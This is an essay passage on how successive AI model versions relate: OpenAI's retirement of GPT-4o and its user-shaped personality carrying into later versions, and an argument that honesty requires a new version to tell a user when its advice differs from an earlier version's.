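OpenAI's notices about retired models mostly concern users. When it announced in January 2026 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT, it said it had earlier brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to adjust and preferred its warmth. It also said their feedback had influenced the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Some of GPT-4o's manner therefore carried over to its successors because customers liked it. If they had found it irritating, the same policy of responding to feedback would have been a reason to remove it.

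Under these provisions, each developer asks all its versions to meet its current rules, not to agree with earlier versions. This makes the versions somewhat alike as a by-product, much as Hedden's single rational prior does for a person's opinions over time. If a developer changes its rules, it will want the next version to differ from the last.

Under the same documents, models should be honest with users, and honesty can require a version to mention its predecessor. If the December version is given the March calculations and tells the surveyor that the culvert will probably fail, it should point out that the earlier advice was different and explain why. Otherwise he may not notice the change or know which answer to trust. The new version owes this explanation to the surveyor, who has to decide what to do, and would owe it even if the earlier advice had come from a rival company's assistant.
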